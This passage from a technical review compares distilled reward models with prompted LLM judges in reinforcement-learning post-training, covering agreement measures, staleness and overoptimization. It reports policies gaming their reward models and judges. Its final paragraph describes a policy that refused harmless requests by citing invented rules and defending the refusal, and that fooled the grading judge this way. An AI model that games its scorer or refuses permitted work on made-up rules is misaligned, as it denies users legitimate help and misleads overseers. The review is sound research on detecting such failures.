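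| Wei and colleagues, after fine-tuning | One model with refined instructions | Language model with a scoring layer, labels from a group of models | GRPO | People | Reward model, by 1.0 to 1.6 points |
| Han and colleagues, code | Qwen2.5 7B | Trained scorer, labels from a judge that saw the answers | GRPO | Automatic tests | Reward model, 54.9% to 51.5% |

A controlled experiment would need a large judge and a small one from the same family. Both would score single responses, and the reward models would learn to predict those scores, so every policy would receive the same kind of score. All the policies would also share the same starting policy, prompts and optimizer. Five policies would then be enough for four useful comparisons.

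| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Large judge against a reward model of the same size trained on its scores | The loss from replacing the judge with a distilled reward model |
| Large reward model against a small one trained on the same scores | The effect of the scorer's size |
| Small reward model trained once against one that researchers regularly retrain on the policy's new responses | The effect of staleness |
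| Small reward model trained on the large judge's scores against the small judge | The better choice when developers can run only a small scorer during training |

People should compare the final responses, and the researchers should control for length. If one policy's true win rate is 56%, they would need about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{0.06^2}\approx 540$$

independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a win rate of 52%, they would need about 4,900. They should also train each policy several times, because the outcome can vary between runs. In He and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the reported variation across three runs was 0.2 points for the most consistent algorithm and 5.2 for PPO. A single run of each design could easily put the wrong one ahead.

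The researchers would also have to evaluate the policies throughout training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that kept earning high rewards from their training judges while a stronger judge rated them lower and lower, so which design produces the better policy can depend on when training stops. For frequent checks, the researchers could use a strong model that isn't used in training, such as GPT-OSS 120B, the external grader in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

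With three runs per policy, this would take 15 training runs. Cost has deterred researchers from even smaller comparisons. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a separate policy with each judge as the strongest test, but uses a knockout tournament instead. Each judge chose a winner from eight responses to the same prompt, and the researchers then checked the quality of the winners. Such a tournament can show which judge selects better responses from a fixed policy, but not what happens after thousands of updates, when the policy has learned to write responses that its scorer rates highly.

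## How closely a distilled reward model reproduces its judge

A reward model trained on a judge's labels sometimes scores a response differently than the judge would, so replacing the judge with it can change training. Researchers measure these errors by checking how often the reward model agrees with the judge, or with the people whose preferences the judge stands in for.

A reward model's rate of agreement with its judge can differ from its rate of agreement with people. Suppose a judge prefers the same response as people do in 80% of pairs, and a reward model agrees with the judge in 90%. The reward model agrees with people when it copies a correct verdict or disagrees with a wrong one. If it disagrees only with correct verdicts, it agrees with people in 70% of pairs, and if it disagrees only with wrong ones, 90%. If its disagreements are independent of whether the judge was right, it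 agrees with people in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of pairs.

### Agreement with the judge and agreement with people

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the same student (a model trained on another model's outputs). The researchers wanted an inexpensive way to check whether step-by-step instructions contain a critical failure, a fault that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. In one example, the instructions for selling a share in an apartment leave out the 30 days co-owners have to respond. GPT-5 labelled 73,000 sets of instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the labels. The student is a trained judge, not a reward model that outputs only a number, but it shows how much of a large judge's behaviour a small model can learn.

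Three people labelled 200 further examples. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83.0% of them and the student on 80.5%, while the student agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5%. The two models therefore disagreed on 19 examples. Because every label is yes or no, exactly one model matched the majority on each of these, GPT-5 on 12 and the student on 7. The student thus reversed 7% of GPT-5's correct labels and 21% of its incorrect ones. This would be expected if training on many labels averages out some of the judge's random errors, although borderline cases could produce the same pattern. GPT-5's lead of five examples is small enough to be due to chance.

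Human labels also limit how high the second measure can go. Agreement between each annotator and the others ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%, so GPT-5 was already close to the level of an individual annotator. Stronger judges don't remove this limit. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), five recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose the labelled response in about 91–94% of RewardBench pairs but only 67–74% of summarization pairs. A reward model that copied any of them perfectly would still disagree with the labels on more than a quarter of the summarization pairs.

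Lee and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences for both judges and reward models. All their reward models were versions of PaLM 2 XS.

| Task | Judge and prompt | Judge | Reward model trained on its labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 L, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 79.3% |
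| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 L, plain prompt with reasoning | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | PaLM 2 L, plain prompt with two examples | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

With the detailed prompt, the reward model trained on the large judge's labels scored below that judge, and the one trained on the small judge's labels scored above its judge. However, Lee and colleagues tested the judges and the reward models on different pairs. For summaries, they tested the judges only on pairs with confident human ratings, and they mention no such filter for the reward models. If the reward models' pairs were harder, the large judge's reward model lost less than the table suggests and the small judge's reward model gained more. On dialogue, where they didn't filter the judge's pairs by confidence, the reward models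 scored only 1.3 and 2.4 points below the judge.

A student's accuracy also depends on its training before distillation. For summarization, Lee and colleagues started their reward models from a version of PaLM 2 XS already trained to summarize Reddit posts, then trained them on AI labels. When they started from the ordinary version instead, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%.

Labels from a strong judge don't guarantee the most accurate reward model. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), researchers took 20,000 pairs from two datasets that came with GPT-4's labels, relabelled them with judges made of short programs, and trained Qwen2.5 3B as a reward model on each set of labels. The reward models trained on the programs' labels scored 3.60 and 4.05 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's, with the largest gains on reasoning and safety.

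### A controlled test with a gold-standard judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, uses verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold standard instead of human labels. This model labelled the training data for smaller judges and later graded the policies trained with them. Because human disagreement can't affect the result, the experiment isolates how well the smaller judges copy gpt-oss-120b, but it can't show whether gpt-oss-120b's verdicts are good.

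The gold-standard judge scored each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. The responses, written by a variety of models, came from Tulu 3, a public preference dataset. After filtering, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 labelled examples.

Some students learned to give the score immediately. Others first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning along with its score, then trained with GRPO. If the correct score was $s$ and the student gave $\hat s$, the reward was

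$$r=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the student gave no valid score. An error of one point cost about 0.01 and an error of three points 0.11. The GRPO stage mainly fixed the format, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The students that didn't reason are the closest thing here to distilled reward models. They kept a language model's output layer but produced only a score, and the researchers used the score's expected value as the reward when training policies.

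To compare students with the gold-standard judge, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all the scores both judges gave. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose the gold-standard judge scores four responses 9, 7, 4 and 2, and a student scores them 8, 7, 5 and 2. Then $D_o$ is 0.5, $D_e$ is about 14.3, and alpha is about 0.97.

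The table shows alpha, multiplied by 100, on 738 test examples from the same dataset.

| Student | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | None | 41.73 |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | None | 60.90 |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | Labels | 87.82 |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | Labels | 89.72 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.10 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Copied reasoning, then GRPO | 85.94 |
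| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.99 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Copied reasoning, then GRPO | 89.34 |

Training on the gold-standard judge's labels more than doubled the 14-billion-parameter student's agreement with the judge when the student did not use reasoning. The judge also wrote a rubric for each instruction, which raised agreement by 19 points before training but only 2 points afterwards. The student could apparently learn much of what the rubric contributed from the scores alone.

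Longer reasoning helped too. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 79.88 when it learned from short reasoning and wrote 43 tokens on average, 85.99 with about 200 tokens, and 89.34 with nearly 1,000. But the 14-billion-parameter student came within two points of that top score without any reasoning.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B to compare pairs. Training raised its agreement with its teacher from 79.8% to 90.0% without reasoning, and from 85.0% to 94.8% with reasoning.

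These agreement figures predicted training results poorly. The 4-billion-parameter student that had copied the teacher's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter student trained only with GRPO had almost identical agreement, at 85.94 and 85.99. Policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter student eventually earned high scores from the gold-standard judge, partly by writing responses that fooled it. Policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter student did not earn high scores, and neither did those trained with the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter student, although it agreed with the gold-standard judge more closely than the other two students.

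### Errors that an average can hide

Some errors that lower alpha do no harm in training. If the student in the example had scored the four responses 8, 6, 3 and 1, always one point too low, alpha would have been 0.94, lower than the 0.97 for scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2. But GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant error would have had no effect on the policy.

High agreement on a varied test set can also hide important errors. Suppose the scores in the test set have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Then $D_e$ is 12.5, and an alpha of 0.878 leaves a typical difference of about 1.2 points between the student and the judge. The student can still separate a very good response from a poor one. But GRPO compares responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and the judge's scores for these might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. If the student's errors stay the same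 size and are unrelated to the judge's scores, alpha within such groups is only about 0.57.

The same thing happens with comparisons. Take an invented test set of 1,000 pairs, in which one response is clearly better in 800 and the two are close in the other 200. A reward model that gets 99% of the clear pairs right and 54% of the close ones has an overall accuracy of 90%:

$$0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.54=0.90.$$

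During training, the proportions may be reversed. If 80% of the pairs in a group are close, the same reward model ranks only 63% of the group's pairs correctly. Its accuracy on each kind of pair is unchanged, but most of the pairs are now close ones, which it ranks little better than chance.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may be misleading, because benchmarks use other models' responses to other prompts, while in training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts. This concern applies even before the policy has changed. In the gold-standard experiment, the students were trained and tested on responses from other models. A more relevant test would have the judge score several of the policy's responses to each prompt, then check whether the reward model ranks them in the same order.

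*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses, and that this can lead to bad policies. This weakens the case for using continuous scores to avoid ties, because GRPO can turn even a tiny, meaningless difference in score into a strong preference.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this error because they leave out ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* proposes measuring instead whether the reward model separates responses that differ in quality and whether it avoids separating those that don't. Its method runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then groups responses whose scores these runs don't reliably separate. Policies trained on the grouped scores were better and showed less reward hacking.

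*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the best overall result, scored 81.2 on these questions. LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter judge, scored 90.6.

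### Accuracy and usefulness in training

In Lee and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the plain prompt led to a more accurate reward model than the detailed prompt but a worse policy, which lost 55% of comparisons even after correction for length. Reward models trained on human labels were the most accurate on all three tasks, but on summaries and helpful dialogue, raters liked the resulting policies no better than those trained with AI labels. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 76% of responses harmless from the policy trained with human labels and 88% from the one trained with AI labels.

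In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used many more reward models to test how a reward model's accuracy relates to how much a language model improves when trained with it. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running each pairing three times, and used another reward model to stand in for true quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative. They found similar patterns when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 or had a GPT model evaluate the trained models.

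Their explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, while the effect of an error on training depends on the policy. In a simplified model of training, each response $y$ has a logit, a number that a softmax turns into a probability. The logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. An incorrect reward for a very unlikely response therefore has almost no effect. An incorrect reward below the average usually does little harm either, because the policy is already moving away from that response, unless it happens to be the best one.

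Some errors even help. Suppose an excellent response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. With accurate rewards, the two logits change as follows:

| Response | Accurate rewards | Mediocre response wrongly scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | $0.01\times1.44\approx0.014$ | $0.01\times1.98\approx0.020$ |
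| Mediocre | $0.30\times1.24\approx0.372$ | $0.30\times(-0.02)\approx-0.006$ |

With accurate rewards, the mediocre response gains probability about 26 times as fast as the excellent one because the policy produces it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on such a response for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent one is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay, even though it is less accurate. The reverse error, giving a mediocre score to a bad response that the policy often produces, can hold up training even when the score is too low for that response to end up as the policy's most likely one.

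Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. It also requires samples from the policy, so the same reward model can have different accuracies for different policies.

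Accuracy is more informative in other settings. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several responses and the policy doesn't change. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that accuracy on held-out recordings of robots attempting tasks correlates strongly with the results of reinforcement learning in robotics. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts the results of both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning much better than other benchmarks do. A test may therefore be more useful when it closely matches what the policy is supposed to learn.

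Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores help in choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning on language models but are not sufficient. Performance could fall considerably when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored highly. The highest-scoring reward model on a leaderboard may therefore be the wrong choice for a particular policy. Developers who distil their own reward model can avoid this mismatch by training a model from the same family as the policy on the judge's labels, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2 XS.

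## Whether reward models go stale as the policy changes

A reward model can closely match its judge's labels on the pairs it was trained on and still go stale, losing accuracy as the policy's responses change during training. The papers that first used staleness as an argument for querying the judge directly offered it as a hypothesis and did not track a reward model's accuracy across policy checkpoints.

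### The initial gap and the growing gap

Let $\rho$ be the model that wrote the labelled responses, $\pi_0$ the policy at the start of training and $\pi_t$ the policy after $t$ steps. Guo and colleagues point out that the reward model scores the kind of response it was trained on only if $\rho=\pi_t$. They distinguish an initial gap between $\rho$ and $\pi_0$ from a growing gap between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$. Developers can close the initial gap by labelling the policy's own responses before training, but the second gap still grows.

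Guo and colleagues tested only the initial gap, by measuring how probable PaLM 2 S's text is under GPT-2 Large. The test involved no reward model and no training, so it can't show that a reward model would misjudge the unfamiliar text. Their control experiment with the same optimizer doesn't isolate staleness either, because the scorers probably differed in size.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more formal argument about the growing gap. Training picks the reward model with the lowest average loss on the responses it sees,

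$$\hat r_{0}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\ell(r)\big],\qquad \hat r_{t}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\ell(r)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward models that the network can represent. If none of them matches the true reward exactly, the best one for the initial policy is generally not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited labels.

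More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. Suppose that summaries improve with length up to 60 words and then get worse, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If all the labelled summaries have 20 to 50 words, it learns that longer is better, and a million more summaries in that range wouldn't change that. When the policy starts writing 90-word summaries, the reward model ranks them above better 60-word ones. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so the example shows that a reward model can go stale but not how large the effect is.

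Staleness is also different from exploitation. A stale reward model makes more errors because the responses are unfamiliar, and its scores may be too high or too low. Exploitation happens when training steers the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. In the example, the reward model would misjudge 90-word summaries whoever wrote them. If the policy writes them because longer summaries score higher, it is exploiting the error. A policy can also exploit errors on familiar responses, so training the reward model on fresh data doesn't rule out reward hacking.

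### Accuracy measured during training

*D2PO* (2024) tests whether a frozen reward model stays accurate as the policy changes, mostly on small artificial tasks for which a program can compute the true reward. One task was to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short text, and another was to use many different nouns. The researchers trained reward models on 50,000 labelled pairs, froze them, and used them to choose the better response in online DPO. During training, they sampled new pairs from the current policy and checked how often the reward model agreed with the true reward.

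Agreement generally fell, most clearly on the word task and a task of working through arithmetic expressions. At some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing.

Staleness may not explain all of this decline. As a policy improves, its responses may become more alike, and a text with 24 of the words is harder to tell from one with 25 than from one with 5. The researchers therefore also tested reward models that they kept updating with new labels on the policy's responses. These stayed above chance and sometimes improved, while the original reward models generally did worse on the same responses. So the later pairs still differed in ways that a reward model could learn. But the updated reward models had seen more labels in total, which may explain some of their advantage.

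A reward model can also be useful before it goes stale. On all four artificial tasks, online DPO with a frozen reward model produced a better policy than offline DPO. On the noun task, the online policy averaged 33.2 different nouns, compared with 12 for the offline policy.

The models had only 125 million parameters in three of these tasks and 1.3 billion in the arithmetic task. In a more realistic test with Llama 2 7B, the true reward came from EurusRM, a strong public reward model. Updating the reward model helped there too, but less, and mainly earlier in training. The near-random accuracies are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a reward model for a modern assistant would go stale.

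### The shelf life of trained judges

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change, from one generation of models to the next. They trained judges on responses from older models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, and tested them on responses from newer ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The older models solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems and the newer ones 42–50%. Each pair of responses contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style.

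The researchers trained each of three language models as a judge in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a combination of the two. This gave nine judges for each set of responses. A judge saw each pair of solutions in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems that the judges had not seen in training.

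| Judges | Older models' responses | Newer models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older models' responses | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on newer models' responses | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Every judge trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points and by 3.6 on average. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. But the untrained judges, which had no judging examples to go out of date, lost 3.5 points. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the newer pairs being harder, perhaps because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

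A better measure of ageing compares judges trained on older responses with judges trained on newer ones, testing both on the same newer responses. The judges trained on newer responses scored 4.1 points higher on average (range 0.3 to 7.6). They scored 1.1 points lower on older responses, so most of their advantage seems to come from matching the training data to the responses being judged, not from newer responses being better training material in general. The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge, where newer training data raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

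Exploitation can't explain these results, because nobody had trained the older or newer models against the judges. But the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 differs from the drift of one policy during training. The judges also gave verdicts as text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reward models that output only a number.

New questions reduced accuracy by about as much as outdated responses did. When judges assessed new responses from the models whose responses they had been trained on, they scored about 5 points lower on unfamiliar mathematics problems than on problems from their training data, and the largest loss was 10.2 points. Untrained judges' average scores on the two sets of problems differed by less than a point, so the unfamiliar problems weren't much harder. Developers can avoid much of this loss by labelling responses to the prompts they will use to train the policy.

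### Refreshing the reward model

The usual remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect new preference labels after a certain number of training steps. Developers pause training, sample pairs of responses from the policy, have the judge label them, retrain the reward model and continue. Doing this too often wastes information in the existing labels, but if developers wait too long, the policy starts producing responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

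New labels can come too late to help. If the policy has learned to open every response with the same flattering sentence, both responses in each new pair will contain it, so the reward model can't learn from the judge's choice that the sentence is a fault. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied responses.

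*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO training. The resulting policies improved faster on the true reward and did better on a separate test than policies trained with a fixed reward model.

Updating an existing scorer may work less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on older responses and trained them further on newer ones. The table shows the judges' accuracy on newer models' responses to unfamiliar mathematics problems.

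| Starting model | Older responses only | Older, then newer | Newer responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

These accuracies don't support Singh and colleagues' claim that continual training largely removes the benefit of starting again with newer responses. The updated judges remained about 4 points behind those trained only on newer responses, and two of the three hardly improved. The gap between older and newer responses narrowed for those two, but mainly because they became worse on the older ones.

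The updated judges made only one pass through the newer data, while the others made three, so longer training might have closed the gap. The updated judges did gain 2.5 to 3.3 points on newer responses to problems from their training data. A brief update may therefore be more useful when the policy keeps training on the same prompts.

### Training the judge on the policy's responses

Developers can close the initial gap by training the scorer on the policy's own responses. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their policy, Qwen3 1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each problem in a hard set, and GPT-OSS 120B labelled each solution correct or incorrect. They then trained Qwen3 32B as a reasoning judge on 18,774 of these examples, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. The judge scored the policy's responses during GRPO without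 seeing the correct answers.

They also trained two otherwise similar judges on solutions by other models. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with each judge.

| Judge | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.20 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted only | 41.88 |
| Trained on responses from Llama 3.1 8B | 41.08 |
| Trained on responses from Qwen3 8B | 40.41 |
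| Trained on the policy's own responses | 43.41 |

Training a judge on another model's responses seems to have been slightly worse than not training it, although each judge became more accurate on new examples of the kind it was trained on. If that result holds up, developers who can't label the policy's own responses may do better to leave the judge as it is.

The differences are small, though, and much of the on-policy judge's lead comes from one competition, the 2024 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT24). The policy trained with the on-policy judge scored 33.3% there, and the one trained with the prompted judge scored 26.7%. These scores equal 10/30 and 8/30, which suggests a single attempt at each of 30 problems. Without this competition, the lead falls from 1.5 points to 0.3 over the prompted judge, and to 1.3 over the other two trained judges.

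The judge also needs to be strong enough to learn from the examples. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to judge its own responses, the policy scored 37.79, compared with 38.84 when they only prompted it to judge. Training barely improved the small judge's accuracy but raised the large judge's by about 10 points.

Aggarwal and colleagues call this on-policy training, but the examples came from the policy before reinforcement learning began, and the judge then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 steps. The experiment therefore suggests that closing the initial gap may help, but it doesn't test whether the judge became less accurate as the policy changed. Developers would have to sample and label responses again during training to deal with the growing gap.

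### Whether a prompted judge also ages

A prompted judge may also become less accurate as the policy changes, because its weights and instructions are fixed, even though it has no labelled pairs to go out of date. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that prompted judges often become unreliable when the policy's responses drift, but they did not measure this.

The untrained judges in Singh and colleagues' study lost 2.7 to 4.7 points of accuracy on newer models' mathematics solutions, probably because the pairs were harder. Retraining on recent responses helps with harder pairs only if the scorer can learn to tell the responses in each pair apart. Otherwise, the developer needs a stronger judge.

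*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained Qwen3 1.7B for 100 steps with a judge's estimated probability of correctness as the reward, and checked all 25,600 responses from each run against an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers throughout training. Responses grew longer, but longer responses did not earn higher rewards. The judge's probabilities, calibrated beforehand on other responses, remained well calibrated on the policy's responses.

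This is encouraging for prompted judges, but 100 steps is a short run (Guo and colleagues trained some policies for about 12,000). The average could also stay steady while the judge got worse at ranking the eight responses in a group, and GRPO depends on that ranking. The task's answers were either right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to judging the quality of a summary.

### Separating staleness from lost fidelity

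A reward model that disagrees with its judge late in training may have gone stale, or it may never have matched the judge well on the kind of responses the policy now produces. To tell these apart, researchers could save the policy at a late step, sample new pairs from it, and have the judge label them. They could then compare several reward models on those pairs. The models should be the same size and trained on the same number of labels, differing only in the source of the responses they were trained on. The table uses invented figures for a policy saved at step 2,000.

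| Source of the reward model's training responses | Agreement with the judge on the policy's pairs at step 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Other models | 72% |
| The policy before training | 76% |
| The policy at step 2,000 | 81% |

Even the newest reward model disagrees with the judge on 19% of pairs, which is lost fidelity. A reward model trained on the initial policy's responses agrees on 76% of pairs instead of 81%, so the growing gap accounts for another 5 points. The initial gap lowers agreement by 4 more, to 72%. If the first reward model agreed with the judge on 90% of held-out pairs from its own dataset, its accuracy has fallen by 18 points. Staleness accounts for 9 of those points, and the other 9 reflect harder pairs, so retraining on recent responses would not recover them.

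Showing that a policy is exploiting its reward model requires one more comparison. Researchers could train a second policy with a different scorer until it has moved about as far from the starting point as the first, then test the first policy's reward model on responses from both. If the reward model overrates the first policy's responses much more than the second's, unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to be the cause.

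Existing papers have run parts of this experiment. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports accuracy separately for the initial policy's responses and for those in a public preference dataset, which helps measure the initial gap. *D2PO* compares the accuracy of old and updated reward models on the changing policy's responses, but it doesn't use a language model judge as the reference in those tests.

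Developers who can't afford to relabel and retrain repeatedly can still watch for warning signs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among scorers, and responses that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. These signs can reveal a problem with the reward, but not whether the reward model is stale, was a poor copy of the judge from the start, or has a weakness that the policy has learned to exploit.

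## Which design is exploited sooner

Policies have learned to exploit both distilled reward models and prompted judges. Small scorers of either kind usually fail sooner than large ones, which counts against replacing a large judge with a small reward model. But a policy that trains long enough can also learn to produce outputs that a large judge wrongly scores highly, and other large judges may make the same mistake.

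### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers had measured this problem in reward models before prompted judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the large one.

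The large model's score, called the gold reward, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. The gain falls to zero when $d$ reaches $e\approx2.7$ times its value at the peak.

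The size of the reward model hardly affected $\alpha$, but larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.40$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.2 and moves it to a KL divergence of 41.

More labels also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for their effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap with a theoretical model. A KL penalty only made the policy stop at an earlier point on the same curve, so developers could have got the same result by ending training sooner.

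Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. If the noise is unrelated to quality and both are normally distributed, a policy that earns a higher measured reward also improves in quality, though by less than the reward suggests. If quality accounts for three quarters of the variance in measured reward, three quarters of any increase in that reward reflects better quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which a high score no longer indicates quality. On this account, the fall involves both staleness and exploitation.

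If that explanation is right, retraining the reward model should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that with $k$ evenly spaced rounds of training, each with a new reward model, the formula becomes $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$. The peak is then $k$ times as far from the starting policy, measured by $d$. They assume $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, which they did not test, and expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

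Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do without a reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues tested policies that were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can. Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so it may have shared some errors with the smaller ones.

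### Training against copies of a strong judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a version of this experiment that is closer to the choice between the two designs. The gold standard is gpt-oss-120b, and the scorers are the Qwen3 models trained on its verdicts. These models agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses. The researchers then used them to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

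Each policy trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the students had not seen, writing eight responses to each. At intervals, both the student and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

All the judges that gave a score without reasoning failed before training ended, even the one with 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and collapsed later, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models.

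The researchers tried two remedies with this largest judge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with KL penalties of four strengths, and the policy exploited the judge every time. They also gave the judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt, and the policy still exploited it.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges received the highest scores in the study from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and did not collapse.

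The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found that the improvement was not real. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge consistently refused harmless requests by citing invented rules, then added text defending the refusal. The reasoning judge did not prevent reward hacking in this case, and gpt-oss-120b did not detect it.

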